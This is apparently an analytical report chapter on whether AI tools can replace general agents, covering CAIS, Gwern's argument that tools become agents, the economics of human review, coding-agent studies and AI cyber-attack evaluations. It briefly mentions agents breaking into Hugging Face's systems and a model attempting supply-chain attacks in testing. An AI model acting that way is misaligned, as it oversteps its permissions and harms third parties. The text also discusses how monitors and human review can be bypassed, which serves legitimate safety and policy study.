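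Tallinn described such a loop in 2011, when no model was good enough to make it dangerous. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it finishes 90% of the time. Real agents can fix some of their mistakes, so they need less accuracy. Even so, a modest improvement in a model's answers can make a useless scaffold work, even if the developer meant only to build a better tool.

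Drexler acknowledges that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that comprehensive services would make general agents easier to build. A service that develops other services could presumably write the scaffold too.

### One model in many jobs

Early readers saw CAIS as much as a new way of thinking about AI as a forecast. In *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, a summary of the 210-page report, Shah says the report's core idea is to look at how people will develop AI. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey (2019) thought Drexler's main aim was to replace the picture of AI that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had promoted.

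Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, made the most detailed objections after several months of conversations with Drexler. He agreed that services would probably replace people in most difficult mental work well before anyone built a single superhuman agent. But he thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

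He argued that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. People also use the same mental abilities for most of their jobs, so it may be cheaper to build one system with those abilities than to build them into every service separately.

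Ngo was largely right about this. The same language model can now translate, summarise and write code, and Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide these services. He also said language models made general agents look easier to build than he had thought. But Ngo thought the first strongly superhuman AI would most likely be an open-ended agent, and language models acquired much of their general ability from text, without acting in the world.

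People still use these models largely as services. In *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of improving, interacting services rather than as an independent agent.

Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* summarises 27 articles from his newsletter, with help from Claude. It puts more weight on how developers organise AI systems than on how narrow each one is. Several AI systems would propose competing plans, and people would choose between the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised systems would then carry out the chosen plan in bounded tasks, while others monitored the results. Drexler compares this to how institutions build spacecraft, and says it would work even if the AI system in every role were superintelligent.

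Aguirre is stricter than Drexler. In the combined systems that *Keep The Future Human* describes, no component comes close to general AI, and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. Taking such a system apart would leave only narrow parts, whereas taking apart Drexler's might leave a very capable general model that needed only a scaffold to act as an agent. Aguirre's version is therefore safer for a plan that withholds general agents, but it is harder to build because good narrow parts do not exist for many jobs.

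### Goals that belong to the whole chain

A chain of services may also behave like an agent without anyone adding a loop. Suppose the health agency updates its services every few months, keeping whichever versions led to the most approved trials. A toxicity predictor that misses some dangers will help more trials get approved, and so will a literature review that leaves out unfavorable studies. After several rounds, the chain could become good at getting trials approved whether or not the vaccines were safe, even though no single service had that goal.

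Drexler recognises that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and calls for more study of when this happens. He is more confident that the services would not collude. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he argues that collusion requires a shared improper goal, which competitors, critics and monitors with opposed jobs are unlikely to have. Preventing collusion does not help in the health agency's case, because the services there do not cooperate. The harm comes from how the agency chooses between versions, and the remedy is to judge the toxicity predictor only by how well it predicts laboratory and trial results. Opposed jobs also protect less when one general model fills all of them, since the critic may miss the same errors as the planner.

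Ngo worried more about the system that coordinates the others. To combine services for unfamiliar tasks, this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans for as long as they took. An overseer with a goal could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

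Drexler's later work partly answers this by having people choose the plan. But someone or something must then coordinate the work, and developers are already giving that job to AI, as in Anthropic's Claude Science.

### People leave the chain to save time

The human decisions in the vaccine table all take time, and some may come to look pointless. Ngo gives the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on how another carries it out, so the company has no reason to keep her. The company may then combine its narrow systems into one that makes its decisions, and give that system an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and told Ngo he considered it more relevant than other threats.

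Drexler's report is more optimistic about important decisions. He accepts that competition will lead people to hand fast, tactical decisions to AI, as in missile defence and financial trading, but he expects them to keep strategic decisions, which are slower and have higher stakes. Powerful people rarely give up authority willingly, and they would lose little by keeping it, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options.

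That may be true of presidents and chief executives, but people with less power perform most of the human steps in the vaccine chain. The immunologist's employer could replace her choice of target with the system's top recommendation without any senior person losing authority. Even senior leaders could end up deciding very little. Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could scan a list of options and make "a quick, gut choice", but the AI system might have written that list and predicted the result of each option.

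The ethics committee would probably last longest, because the agency cannot legally run the trial without its approval. The law doesn't require the other experts' steps, so the agency would drop those first.

### What keeps a chain from becoming an agent

A lack of capability is the most dependable barrier. A program that predicts toxicity cannot negotiate with suppliers or write software, even when it is connected to a protein designer. But the chain also needs services that read scientific papers and draft trial plans, and developers will probably use general models for both. The chain will then have the capabilities that the narrow programs lack, and these will increase as the models improve.

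Missing connections are a weaker barrier. The health agency can deny its services internet access, a lasting memory and the ability to call one another. This prevents many accidents, and customers who can reach a service only through the developer's own software can't add the connections themselves. But the developer, or a thief with a copy of the model, could add them with a little programming.

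A chain that includes general models must therefore be restrained mainly by a rule. The technical limits make the rule easier to enforce. If every transfer between services needs a person's signature, an inspector can look for transfers without one, and an engineer who builds a shortcut can't claim it was an accident. But a developer that wanted to build a general agent would already have most of the parts.

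Without such a rule, the second premise of the argument is only half true. Developers can build useful tools, but only the narrow ones will remain tools without the rule. A leader could impose the rule on its own services. Extending it to everyone else would be much harder, and Ngo advised against relying on global coordination to stop people from building agents with unlimited goals, because people are generally bad at such coordination.

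## What is lost economically without agents

The health agency in the vaccine example would save time if it let its services run without people. The plan's third premise, that tools yield most of the value general agents would yield, implies that the agency would gain little else. The writer Gwern disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents outperform tools because they do not have to wait for people, and that they learn better because they can choose what to learn from.

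### Waiting for people

His first argument rests on Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose people must do 20% of a job and AI does the rest ten times faster. The job then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would be at most five times faster, or at most twice as fast if people had to do half the work.

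| Share of the work people still do | AI does its part 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Removing people from a job becomes more valuable as AI gets faster. When AI is ten times as fast as people, cutting the human share of the work from 20% to 5% nearly doubles the speed of the job. When AI is 100 times as fast, the same cut makes the job three and a half times as fast.

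Gwern argues that if a person accounts for half the delay in each high-frequency trading decision, the trading program can never run more than twice as fast, which he calls a crippling disadvantage. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

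Trading and chess programs are narrow, so these examples hurt the case for the plan less than they seem to. Under the plan, a bank could still let a program trade without a person involved. The plan causes economic losses only where a job mixes so many kinds of work that no narrow agent can do it.

Amdahl's law also treats the human share as fixed, although better tools can shrink it. With Lean's checker, for example, a mathematician can accept a result without reading millions of lines of proof. The law also describes how long one job takes, while a business sometimes cares more about total output. A manager who approves thirty translations a day delays each one, but she reduces the firm's output only if she runs out of time to approve them all.

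The same arithmetic limits agents. If an agent does 80% of a job and a person has to do the remaining 20%, the job can get at most five times faster, just as with a tool. An agent might design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months while doctors watched for side effects. Letting the agent skip the scientist who approves the design might save a week out of several years. An agent can escape the limit only by doing nearly everything in a job, which in most jobs would require a general agent.

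### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument uses "action" broadly, to include a network's choices about which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute before answering, which examples to train on and which experiment to run next. These choices save effort because most data add little to what a system has already learned.

Suppose chemists want to find the temperature at which an enzyme stops working, to within a thousandth of the possible range. They would need roughly 1,000 tests if they chose temperatures at random, but only ten if they always tested the midpoint of the remaining range, because each test halves the range and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random tests but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. Gwern presents this as a result for a toy problem, and cites gains of 50% or more over simple designs for more ordinary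 experiments.

AlphaGo is a more impressive case. It first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in human games.

Most of these advantages do not require a general agent. Modern chatbots already choose which parts of their input to focus on, and they can think longer about a hard question while still only printing an answer. AlphaGo explored inside a computer, and the trained system can recommend moves to a person. The chemists could run the ten tests themselves with a program suggesting each temperature, as they could with experiments proposed by a Scientist AI.

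The argument is much stronger where learning takes a huge number of attempts and nobody has a good simulation. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. Random movements almost never succeed, so a fixed set of recordings would contain no successes to learn from. The arm has to learn by trial and error, with far too many attempts for a person to approve each one. The arm could be permitted as a narrow agent, but running a company may be hard to learn for the same reason. A developer that never let its systems learn from acting would probably have worse AI managers and negotiators than a rival that did. The loss would be greatest for a Scientist AI, because its developers are not allowed to select it for the effects of its answers.

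### The proof that an agent can match a tool

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. Let T be the set of things a tool can do, such as printing an answer, and let A be the set of things an agent can do. An agent can print answers too, so A contains everything in T. If V is the value of an option, then

max<sub>A</sub> V ≥ max<sub>T</sub> V

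because adding options cannot make the best one worse. Where acting does not help, the agent can simply decline to act.

Gwern states that the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting does not help, and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The first condition is hard to meet, because the inequality compares the best available choices, but an owner gets the results of the choices the agent actually makes.

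Suppose letting an agent act without approval saves $50 of staff time per task, but once in 1,000 tasks it does $100,000 of damage that a person would have prevented. The expected damage is $100 per task, so the owner loses an average of $50 per task and should keep the approval step. An agent that recognised the dangerous tasks could ask for approval only on those and would do better than the tool, as the proof shows, but one that didn't recognise them would do worse, even though it could always have declined to act.

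If the damage falls on strangers and the owner never has to pay for it, the owner gains $50 per task by removing the approver, while society as a whole loses $50. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes would make the owner pay for the damage. Without it, a company may find agents more profitable than tools even where they are worth less to society as a whole.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models growth as limited by the cost of having people verify AI work. In this model, companies that deploy more agents than people can check produce "counterfeit utility", output that looks valuable but erodes the economy's capital. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that harm may arrive sooner than the benefits, because growth speeds up only after nearly every bottleneck is removed, while a bad actor can do great damage by breaking one link in a chain.

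The proof also leaves out running costs. An agent that searches, tests and retries uses more computation than a model that answers once, and on an easy question the extra computation may not improve the answer.

### Weak links

Economists have extended the idea behind Amdahl's law to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy that needs many different tasks, where plenty of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it does. Suppose AI could perform without limit the tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. GDP would then be multiplied by

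(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the work a remote worker could do at a computer accounts for about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, automating all of that work without limit would raise GDP by 18% in their calculation (the formula gives closer to 19%). The gain is small because the economy would still be short of builders, nurses and lorry drivers.

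The gain depends heavily on σ, however. Automating the same third of the economy would raise GDP by 50% if σ were 0.5, and by 238% if it were 0.75. If σ were 1, the model would put no limit on the gain.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future automation. If it continues in its historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher in the simulations than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti reconstructed the history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over.

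Others expect the bottlenecks to give way much sooner. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, uses a single fixed number to represent how human and AI labour combine. Its documentation calls this quite simplified, since the real pattern probably varies by task and over time. Nobody has measured σ for an economy full of capable agents.

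In the long run, the weak-link model implies a larger loss from relying on tools than its modest early numbers suggest. With σ at 0.3, automating 95% of all tasks without limit would multiply output by about 3.6. Automating the last 5% as well would remove this ceiling on output. An agent that can do most tasks is therefore worth only somewhat more than a good tool, but one that can do every task, including physical ones, could be worth vastly more.

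Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in productivity that more capital and labour cannot explain would have disappeared, even though the machines already in use would have kept improving. This result counts against Aguirre's hope that people mainly need better instruments. But most of the machines behind that growth, including combine harvesters and automatic lifts, were narrow. The plan permits new machines of this kind, so it would forgo only the automation that needs a general system.

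### Research or ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of AI's economic value lies outside the scientific research that supporters of tool AI tend to talk about. US output per worker grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they estimate that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job.

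A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett estimate is five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They therefore expect AI companies to earn more from agents that can browse the internet and operate office software than from brilliant scientific assistants.

Fully automating science may require agents. Erdil and Barnett judged that six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform needed only abstract reasoning, and only one of those six was among the five most important. The other tasks involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. A tool can help with all of these, but a person still has to do them.

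Their case is about where the value lies, and they accept that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. They point out that a company captures only part of the benefit of its research, because others copy and build on the results. A company will therefore tend to see a larger gap in value between agents and research tools than society does.

GDP also leaves out much of what people want from AI. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones thinks discussions of AI pay too little attention to possible gains in health. If research tools gave people several more decades of healthy life, few would much mind going without the extra office work that agents could have done.

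### Pipelines and agents in coding

The best evidence on how much autonomy adds comes from programming, where developers have tried the same work with and without it. SWE-bench, a test published in 2023, measures how well a system can repair faults that users reported in real software. Its first baseline was a fixed pipeline in which a search program chose the relevant files and a language model wrote the repair in one attempt. The best model solved about 2% of the problems.

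In 2024, SWE-agent let a model decide which files to open, what to edit and when to run the tests, and it solved about 12% of the software problems it was tested on. Later that year, a system called Agentless used a fixed sequence instead. It located the faulty code, wrote several candidate repairs, tested them and picked one. On an easier set of 300 problems, Agentless solved 32%, compared with 18% for SWE-agent, and cost less to run. A well-designed pipeline could therefore beat an agent at a time when models often went wrong in long tasks.

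A pipeline suits repairing a reported fault unusually well because the steps are nearly the same each time, but it suits building a new product less well. Letting models choose the steps also has fewer drawbacks as they make fewer mistakes per step. Companies have since adopted coding agents widely, so it is now more useful to compare the kinds of AI that programmers use at work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compare autocomplete with coding agents, using data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI system with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (recorded changes to a program) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended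 brought it to 180%.

Much less of the added coding work reached users as released software. The full set of systems increased the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and software releases by 30%. Autocomplete alone had increased releases by 10%. Compared with autocomplete, agents therefore raised releases by only about 18%, although they doubled the number of commits.

That 18% is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the value gap, but its baseline is autocomplete, an old and weak tool. The gap would probably be smaller against a current chatbot that drafts whole functions for a developer to check. The figure may also understate the gap, because the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, and companies have had little time to reorganise around agents. Finally, the matching cannot rule out that developers adopt agents just when they expect to be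 busy.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the fading gains to the human stages of the work, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. Customers may be another bottleneck. Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not risen in any of them.

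### What happens to human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) describes what one company did when reviewers became the bottleneck. AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposals to change shared code). The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

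If both shares start from the same baseline, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, while the number that humans did review grew about 2.4 times. If the company had kept its old standard of reviewing 89% of changes, with the same effort, it could have accepted only about 2.4 times as many changes as before, instead of 3.1 times. Its output would have been nearly a quarter lower, at least as measured in pull requests.

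Reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others, and those changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance, so reviewers had not simply become lazy. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by having work bypass human review, which is what Gwern predicts in his first argument.

The pattern is weaker elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this difference. Among contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents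 arrived, so the agents cannot explain all of the difference.

### Adoption and revenue

Most businesses are far from the point where human review limits them. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Agents are also concentrated in a few departments. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents are scaling them in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

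Simpler systems also have plenty of room to spread. The National cites Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis research which found that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. The article argues that companies could gain a great deal from the models they already have by connecting them to their own data and redesigning their work. It also cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks on code they knew well when they used early-2025 AI systems.

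This helps the plan in the short term, since a company that has barely used chatbots loses little without general agents. But the average company has little influence on what AI developers build. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of model developers' enterprise revenue. If those customers want agents, developers have a strong reason to build them, even if many other firms would be content with tools.

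An AI company's total revenue doesn't show how much it would lose by selling only tools, because the total doesn't separate tools from agents. Zvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and that figure includes both. A customer can use the same subscription to ask a question or to run a coding agent all night, and a software firm that buys access to a model can build a tool or an agent with it. Even a company that published a breakdown would have to decide whether a coding assistant counts as an agent when the user approves every command.

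### The case for augmenting workers

Some economists and computer scientists think the race to replace workers is a poor investment. Unger and Narayanan argued in 2026 that AI can develop in more than one direction, and that research puts too much effort into automating human labour and too little into helping people and AI work together. They accept some automation but consider trying to automate everything deeply unpromising, both technically and economically.

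Unger and Narayanan propose building systems that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, respond fast enough for a real conversation, and let people steer them throughout the work. They imagine coding agents that produced only finished programs in machine code. Programmers could not read or change these programs, so the agents would replace programmers instead of helping them. Unger and Narayanan think AI in law, medicine and many sciences is closer to that situation, because those fields have no public record of how people do the work step by step.

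Faster and more legible systems would also ease the bottleneck in Amdahl's law. If a lawyer can see how a system reached its conclusion, she can check it in less time, so her share of the work shrinks while she stays involved. But this is a research programme, and no one has yet shown that it can compete. It relies mainly on records of how people work, and Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already collecting these, often to train agents that will replace those people.

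Some evidence suggests that expertise still matters. Anthropic found in its own usage data that success with Claude Code, its coding agent, depended on how well people understood their problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. This shows that agents and experts currently complement each other, but not that experts would do as well with a tool that took no actions itself.

In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu suspects that each time developers retrain a general model to score well on coding, legal work and mathematics, they distort its behaviour elsewhere. He blames this for the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks AI that does only legal work, with carefully chosen measures of success, would cause fewer problems. If he is right, general agents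 will remain unreliable, and the cost of checking and repairing their work should be subtracted from their apparent value.

Acemoglu admits that he cannot know whether his suspicion is correct, because nobody can see inside the models well enough. The success of general models in mathematics counts against the idea that broad training produces only brittle skill. He also accepts that a domain-specific product will realistically use some of a general model's abilities, so his proposal would reduce what companies deploy more than what they build.

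Narayanan has a further reason to expect the gap to open slowly. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he writes that factory owners first used electricity as a drop-in replacement for the steam engine and gained little. The large gains came after 40 years, once they had rearranged their buildings and workforces around it. He expects AI to take decades too. The comparison applies well to systems that need people to reorganise work around them, but less well to a general agent, which might do some of the reorganising itself.

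### How large the value gap might be

Withholding general agents loses little economically today. If agents let developers release 18% more software than autocomplete does, and software is 2% of the economy, the direct gain from agents is at most about 0.4% of GDP. Other industries have adopted agents less, so the total gain is probably below 1% of GDP.

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rough idea of how the gap could grow. Suppose future general agents could do all computer work without limit, while tools could do all of it except what people keep for themselves, such as setting goals and approving results. The table shows the increase in GDP over today's level.

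| | Tools, with people keeping half of computer work | Tools, with people keeping a fifth | General agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| σ = 0.5 | 20% | 36% | 50% |

The value gap then ranges from about 5% to 30% of GDP, or about $1.5 trillion to $9 trillion a year in a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. Tools yield about three-quarters of the benefit if people keep a fifth of the work, but only about 40% if they keep half. With either value of σ, the third premise holds if people need to keep at most about 40% of computer work.

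These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The formula leaves out the movement of workers into the remaining tasks, which would raise every number in the table. It also leaves out faster research and any damage agents might do.

The share of work that people keep matters most for whether tools provide most of the value. That share depends partly on design, since systems that are easy to check reduce it. Laws that require a signature on every decision increase it. The elasticity σ matters more for the size of the gap in dollars. Agents' reliability also matters, because an agent whose every result needs checking saves little more time than a tool.

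The largest uncertainty is physical work, all of which is done by people in this calculation. If general agents could also run robots well enough to build houses and care for patients, they would remove the bottleneck that keeps all these numbers small. The plan would allow narrow robots for many of those jobs, but not for work that requires one system to handle whatever comes up. If much of the economy needed such systems, tools would produce only a small part of what general agents could, and the third premise would be false.

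## Whether tools are enough for defence

A country might accept a somewhat smaller economy to avoid general agents, but it would not accept being unable to protect its hospitals and power stations from a rival that had such agents. The plan's fourth premise is that tools can provide this protection, and most of the evidence comes from cyber security. Defenders have to find and fix weaknesses in their software and respond to attacks. They may have months to search their own code but only minutes to stop an intruder, so waiting for a person to act is much more harmful in some of these tasks than in others.

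### How well general agents attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and lets AI models attack them. One simulation takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

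Nobody was defending that network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models. AISI then built a better-protected network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

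A set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, and the network had automatic protection but no security staff. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget or a better scaffold could well improve them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks by themselves. But he warned that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

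The security lab Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and devices. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. If that remains true, defenders can do much of their work in advance, when people have time to take part.

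Defenders may not have long to prepare. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because such models trail the leaders by four to six months. On simulated networks the lag is about seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A country that withheld general agents would therefore have to defend itself against criminals who had them, as well as rival states.

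### Finding weaknesses

A defender can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. The search takes thousands of small steps, such as opening files and running the program on unusual inputs, which is too many for people to approve one by one. They don't need to if the search runs on a sealed copy, has a fixed budget and ends in a report. A person then decides what to do about the flaws.

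But the search has to be very thorough, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker's agent would find any given flaw 95% of the time. The attacker can expect to find nine or ten flaws if the defender has removed 90, but only about one if the defender has removed 99. A small advantage for agents in finding flaws could therefore make a large difference to security.

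In April 2026, a public dispute began over whether defenders need the most capable general models to find software flaws. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and gave the model only to selected organisations. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could reproduce much of the same analysis. He works for AISLE, a company whose flaw-finding system can use any developer's models. His team gave eight inexpensive models the function containing one of Anthropic's showcase flaws to assess, and all eight found the flaw.

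A reader then suggested giving the models the repaired version. Of the six models Fort's team tested on it, only one classified the code as safe in all three attempts, and three reported a flaw every time. False alarms like these can make a search useless. If a program has 10,000 functions and a model wrongly flags a fifth of them, someone has to sort through 2,000 false reports to find the few real flaws. Fort says that bad reports ended the reward scheme for finding flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

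Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran a harder test, described in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file that contained a flaw, without hints about what was wrong. None of them, including three leading general models, reliably found either of two flaws that Mythos Preview had found. They did much better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. On one flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then identified the mechanism in all eight attempts, and an open model did so in six.

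Both companies had a commercial interest in their results, but the results are compatible. Cheap models can often recognise a flaw once they are pointed to the right part of the code. An ordinary program can do some of the work of finding that part, and Semgrep found that this worked better than giving a model the whole file. AISLE's system combines programs and models in this way, and Fort says outside parties have validated more than 180 of the flaws it has found. This is better evidence than either test with showcase flaws, because nobody knew about these flaws beforehand.

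However, the cheap models in these tests were general language models. The tests compare them with more expensive general models and do not show that a model trained only on security could replace either kind.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested systems built only to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The teams could not intervene once the systems had started (*PatchIsland*, 2026), though the organisers checked the repairs by hand afterwards.

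DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA was reporting on its own competition, but it published the systems' code for others to examine.

These systems were narrow agents, so the plan would allow them. Most relied on general language models for part of the work but gave them varying amounts of freedom. Trail of Bits, which came second, used fixed sequences of steps and avoided expensive reasoning models, using cheaper ones only where ordinary software fell short. Theori, which came third, let its models work much more independently. One contest with 2025 models cannot settle which approach is better, but it shows that a well-designed narrow system can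 compete with a more agent-like one at finding flaws.

### Fixing them

Teams in the DARPA final submitted repairs after 45 minutes on average. Health-care organisations take 491 days on average to repair a flaw, and other sectors take 60 to 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. These delays come mostly from testing and installing the new version; a hospital, for example, cannot restart a scanner while a patient is inside it. Waiting a day for an engineer to read the AI's repair would add little to them.

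The NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours. A person can still approve a repair in that time, but there could be too many repairs to review. If AI found 5,000 flaws and each repair took four hours to review, the reviews would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 years of one person's full-time work. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software could not afford that, but a government easily could, so a state following the plan would need to pay for their reviewers.

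One review can protect everyone who uses the program, so the work of reviewing does not grow with the number of computers. Speed matters more after the repair is published, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Automatic updates can close the gap between publishing a repair and installing it, and they do not require general intelligence.

Organisations also have to fix mistakes in how they set up their systems. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test copy of their research platform for weaknesses. They found and repaired several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People chose the changes throughout, and nothing suggests that this was too slow.

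### Rewriting software with proofs

Defenders would have fewer flaws to find if they could prove that certain kinds were absent. Such proofs are part of the Apollo-style programme that Aguirre proposes for the US government in Keep The Future Human. The programme would also fund scientific uses of AI in partnership with government research agencies. Aguirre argues that it would provide far more security than a race to build general AI, and that it needs government-scale investment and common standards.

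To rewrite a program in provably secure form, engineers first specify what it must never do, such as write outside its own memory. An AI system then writes a new version and a proof that it meets the specification. A small program checks the proof, so the engineers do not have to trust the AI or understand every line. If the proof fails, the AI can try again.

This suits tools well because the output is text that a program can check before anyone uses it. No single decision is urgent, because the old program can keep running until the new one is ready. An agent might finish sooner by installing its own work, but skipping a day of human approval would save little time in a project that took years.

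People have done this by hand on a small scale. In 2009, Australian researchers finished proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof and its supporting software took about 20 person-years. At that rate, the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 90,000 person-years, which is why Aguirre's proposal needs AI. AI has since written far longer machine-checked proofs in mathematics, although old software is often harder to specify than a theorem.

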